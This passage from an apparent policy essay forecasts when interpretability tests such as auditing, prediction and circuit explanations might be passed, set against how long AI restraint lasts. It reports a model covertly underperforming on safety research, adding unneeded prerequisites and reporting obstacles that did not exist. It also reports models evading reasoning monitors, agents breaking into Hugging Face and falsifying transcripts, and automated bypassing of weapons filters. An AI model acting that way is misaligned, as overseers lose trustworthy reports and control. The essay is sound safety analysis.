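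The question resembles a circuit test but is more demanding in one way, because it concerns ordinary users rather than expert assessors. It does not cover whether auditors could find a hidden objective without a full explanation.

The survey is also three years old, and AI forecasts from that period have proved inaccurate. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public had expected far too little progress, AI experts had come closer but still expected too little, and company leaders had expected slightly too much.

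Todd's finding does not imply that interpretability will also beat expectations, because he scored forecasts of measures such as benchmark results and revenue, which companies spend enormous sums to improve. In interpretability, insiders have more often expected too much. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both scaled back their ambitions, and Amodei, a company leader, is about to miss the earlier reading of his target. Todd's finding matters here mainly because it concerns the models themselves. If they improve faster than people expect, researchers will have better AI assistants, but they will also have to explain more capable models.

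### Whether AI can do the research

The strongest reason to expect faster progress is that AI assistants are improving. Google DeepMind says that "interpretability agents are the worst they will ever be" and wants researchers to learn now how to use them. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI #193*, Anthropic has told investors that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress.

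Automation has already helped Anthropic meet one safety goal early. In February 2026 the company set out to build an internal method for getting around its chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. The company gave itself until 1 January 2027 and was only moderately confident it would succeed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished on 6 October, using an automated system.

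That goal suited automation because a program can check whether an attack worked. Programs can also check the results of auditing games and prediction tests. Circuit explanations are harder to check, so AI researchers will probably speed up that test the least. Automation can fail even when answers are checkable. Claude Fable 5, for example, spent a night adjusting forecasting tools without success.

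A more awkward problem emerged in August, when OpenAI's staff noticed that GPT-6 Astra was doing poor work on safety research. According to their report, which OpenAI published in November and Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the model added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* reports that one researcher made no headway for days on an evaluation of sabotage, then progressed rapidly after switching to another model.

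To measure the effect, OpenAI wrote pairs of programming tasks with the same underlying code. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like capabilities work. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored essentially the same on both versions.

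OpenAI then left out various groups of runs to see what was behind the gap:

| Runs left out | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6 percentage points |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also those where the model wrote that it would secretly hold back | 4.7 |
| Also those where its reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

The written reasoning therefore usually contained a hint of doubt but not the decision to do less, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was strategically trying to obstruct safety research. The simplest explanation is excessive caution, since telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. Some of the work, such as training another model to evade monitoring, would look suspicious to a cautious model.

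The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. One automated grader tended to score covert underperformance higher than both open refusal and full effort, but OpenAI could not show that this was the cause. Researchers could remove the gap by subtracting the weight changes associated with one training dataset, but further experiments did not show that the dataset alone explained it. Although they had full access to the model and could reproduce the fault at will, they could not identify its cause.

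The direct slowdown to interpretability research seems bearable. If AI at full effort made the work four times as fast, an AI that completed five-eighths as much would still make it two and a half times as fast. False negatives could do more damage, because a team that asks an AI to test 20 ideas may drop a good one that the AI quietly gave up on. Teams can describe the work in neutral terms, repeat it with a different model, or mix in problems whose solutions they already know. These precautions take time, but they should preserve most of the speed-up.

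### Whether models are becoming harder to read

Models' written reasoning is becoming less dependable. OpenAI tests how well a model can alter its reasoning when told to, because a model that can do this may also be able to hide something from a monitor. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%, for reasoning of about 1,000 tokens. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning.

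GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, continued the trend. The system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes more signs of evaluation awareness and a better ability to evade reasoning monitors in some tests. The model was also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) quotes Pachocki telling reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that as models become more capable, "understanding exactly what they can do gets harder."

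It is less clear whether models' internals are getting harder to read. Cammarata thinks larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. Reasoning that a model doesn't write down has to happen in its activations, so a tool that reads them may find more.

Google DeepMind warns that most interpretability methods study the computation behind a single token and don't extend to long reasoning. A model picks each token partly at random, and each choice affects everything that follows. Researchers can work around this by keeping the beginning of a chain of reasoning and generating the rest many times. For example, they might generate it 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it. If the chance of a right answer differs between the two sets, the sentence affected the answer. This method shows which steps are important but doesn't explain the computation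 inside them. Google DeepMind also expects developers to move eventually to models that reason in numbers instead of words, and it has no established tools for studying them.

Practical obstacles can matter as much as scientific ones. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that METR's 91-page report never mentions activations or interpretability. The investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, and METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of those it checked. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Nobody can test their understanding of a model they can't run, so any requirement to understand models should also require developers to keep every tested model available.

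### A forecast for each test

The forecasts below are judgements about the strongest model on general release at each date, and they assume that an outside evaluator chooses the material. If the yearly rate is *a*, the chance that somebody passes within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*at*).

| Test | Yearly rate | By December 2027 | By December 2028 | By December 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors find 34 of 34 planted objectives | 0.20 | 18% | 33% | 55% |
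| Internals improve forecasts by a useful amount | 0.12 | 11% | 21% | 38% |
| Auditors find 349 of 349 planted objectives | 0.04 | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| An adversary finds no error in the circuit explanations in 300 attempts | 0.03 | 3% | 6% | 11% |

The auditing test for unsupervised agents is the most likely to be met in time because researchers can practise on it, automate it and score it. It is still much harder than it looks, because a team that finds 95% of objectives has only a 17% chance of finding 34 in a row (0.95³⁴), and a team that finds 98% has only a 50% chance. A weak auditor using the best tool in AuditBench succeeded 58% of the time, and success on the hardest targets was far lower. A stronger auditor will close some of that gap, but probably not all of it within a year.

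The test for research agents requires a score of 349 out of 349. To have an even chance of passing, a team could miss no more than about one objective in 500. The forecast might be too low if AI red teams are good at inventing hundreds of different objectives.

With enough situations, even a negligible gain would meet the prediction test's proposed pass mark of two standard errors. In the earlier example, a gain of 0.002 would pass after 10,000 situations, which would cost perhaps $10,000–20,000. This forecast assumes a stricter mark, under which the internals team's Brier score must also be at least a fifth lower than the records team's. No activation-reading tool has come close to that in a fair comparison. The main reason for optimism is that researchers have hardly tried using circuit explanations or altered activations for this kind of prediction.

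The circuit test is the least likely to be met in time. Google DeepMind and Anthropic no longer concentrate on it, the best complete explanations cover tiny networks, and 300 adversarial attempts would expose most of the gaps in a partial explanation. Without Cammarata's result, the yearly rate would be closer to 0.02.

Each of these chances is for a single test. An unsupervised agent also needs accurate forecasts of its behaviour and a working monitor, and these extra requirements might lower the yearly rate from 0.20 to about 0.15. A research agent has to pass all three tests and needs a stricter monitor, so its chance of meeting every requirement by the end of 2030 is probably below 10%.

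There is perhaps a 15% chance that a neutral assessor would say Amodei's 2027 target had been met by the end of that year. The word "reliably" sets a high bar, although "most model problems" is not an especially high one.

### The race between two dates

Suppose researchers meet a test at yearly rate *a* and restraint ends at yearly rate *b*, with both rates constant and independent. The chance that the test is still unmet and restraint still in force after *t* years is e^(−(*a*+*b*)*t*). The chance that the test comes first is then

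∫₀^∞ *a* e^(−(*a*+*b*)*t*) d*t* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.5, the average wait would be five years for the test and two years for the end of restraint. The chance that the test comes first would be 0.2/0.7, or 29%.

A US law that withholds a new kind of agent for about two years corresponds to a rate of 0.5 per year. Voluntary restraint lasting about four months corresponds to a rate of 3 per year. A joint slowdown by the US and China might last four years on average, which gives a rate of 0.25 per year.

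| Chance that the test comes first | Voluntary restraint | US law | US and China together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 of 34 planted objectives | 6% | 29% | 44% |
| Useful gain in forecasts | 4% | 19% | 32% |
| 349 of 349 planted objectives | 1% | 7% | 14% |
| Circuit explanations without an error | 1% | 6% | 11% |

On these figures, restraint would usually end before researchers met any given test. Voluntary restraint would rarely last long enough, even if research sped up. Doubling the auditing rate to 0.4 would raise the chance of meeting a test in time only from 6% to 12%, whereas replacing voluntary restraint with a law would raise it to 29%.

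Even under Amodei's optimistic forecast, the law would be more likely to end before the research reached his goal. If "bet strongly" means an 85% chance, reaching the goal within ten years implies a yearly rate of about 0.19, and within five years, about 0.38. If the law lasts two years on average, the research would come first 28–43% of the time.

Automated AI research might help less than one would expect, because the chance depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*. If AI doubled the speed of interpretability research but also helped rivals catch up twice as fast, the chance would remain 29%. Automation improves the odds only if it speeds up the research more than it shortens the restraint. That gives governments and companies a reason to use AI labour to understand models while limiting its use for making them more capable. Anthropic's recent transfers are a small step in this direction.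 Mathur reports that the company moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, mainly from teams that train and run its models, and then decided to move more than 100 others.

The constant rates are also a simplification, and probably a flattering one. Suppose the auditing test requires two advances in succession, such as better tools and then a realistic way of planting objectives, and each takes two and a half years on average. The total is still five years, but the chance of finishing before the law ends falls to

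(0.4/0.9)² ≈ 20%

because researchers are less likely to finish unusually early.

A late start for the restraint would work in the researchers' favour. If a binding law has to wait about two years, until after Trump's term, the chance that auditors pass before the law ends rises to

1 − e^(−0.2 × 2) × 0.5/0.7 ≈ 52%

though this includes the cases where they pass before the law even begins. By then they will also be working on more capable models, and the pass mark should be higher.

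Finally, the same event could shift both dates. A serious accident could make restraint last longer and bring more money into the research, both of which would improve the odds of meeting a test in time. A collapse in AI companies' finances might instead slow progress in both capabilities and interpretability.

### What would change the forecasts

Some results from the coming year would be informative enough to justify revising these numbers:

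| Test | Would raise the forecast | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing | An AI auditor finds at least 30 of 34 varied objectives in copies of a current model, with few false accusations | Stronger auditors still find fewer than half of the hardest planted objectives |
| Prediction | An internals team beats a well-equipped records team on an agent's behaviour in new situations | Circuit explanations and altered activations bring no gain either |
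| Circuits | Independent groups confirm Goodfire's result in a closed frontier model and use it to predict failures that nobody had seen | Descriptions of neurons turn out to be vague, or fail on unusual text |
| All three | Investigators of the next serious incident find its cause in the model's internals | Companies adopt models that reason in numbers, or covert underperformance spreads to other models |

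If the auditing result also came in, it would justify doubling the yearly rate to 0.4, which would raise the chance of meeting the test before a two-year law expires from 29% to 44%. If stronger auditors still failed on the hardest objectives, that would justify halving the rate to 0.1, which would cut the chance to 17%. For circuit explanations, even tripling the rate would give only a 15% chance, so a legislator who insists on that test should plan for a delay much longer than two years.
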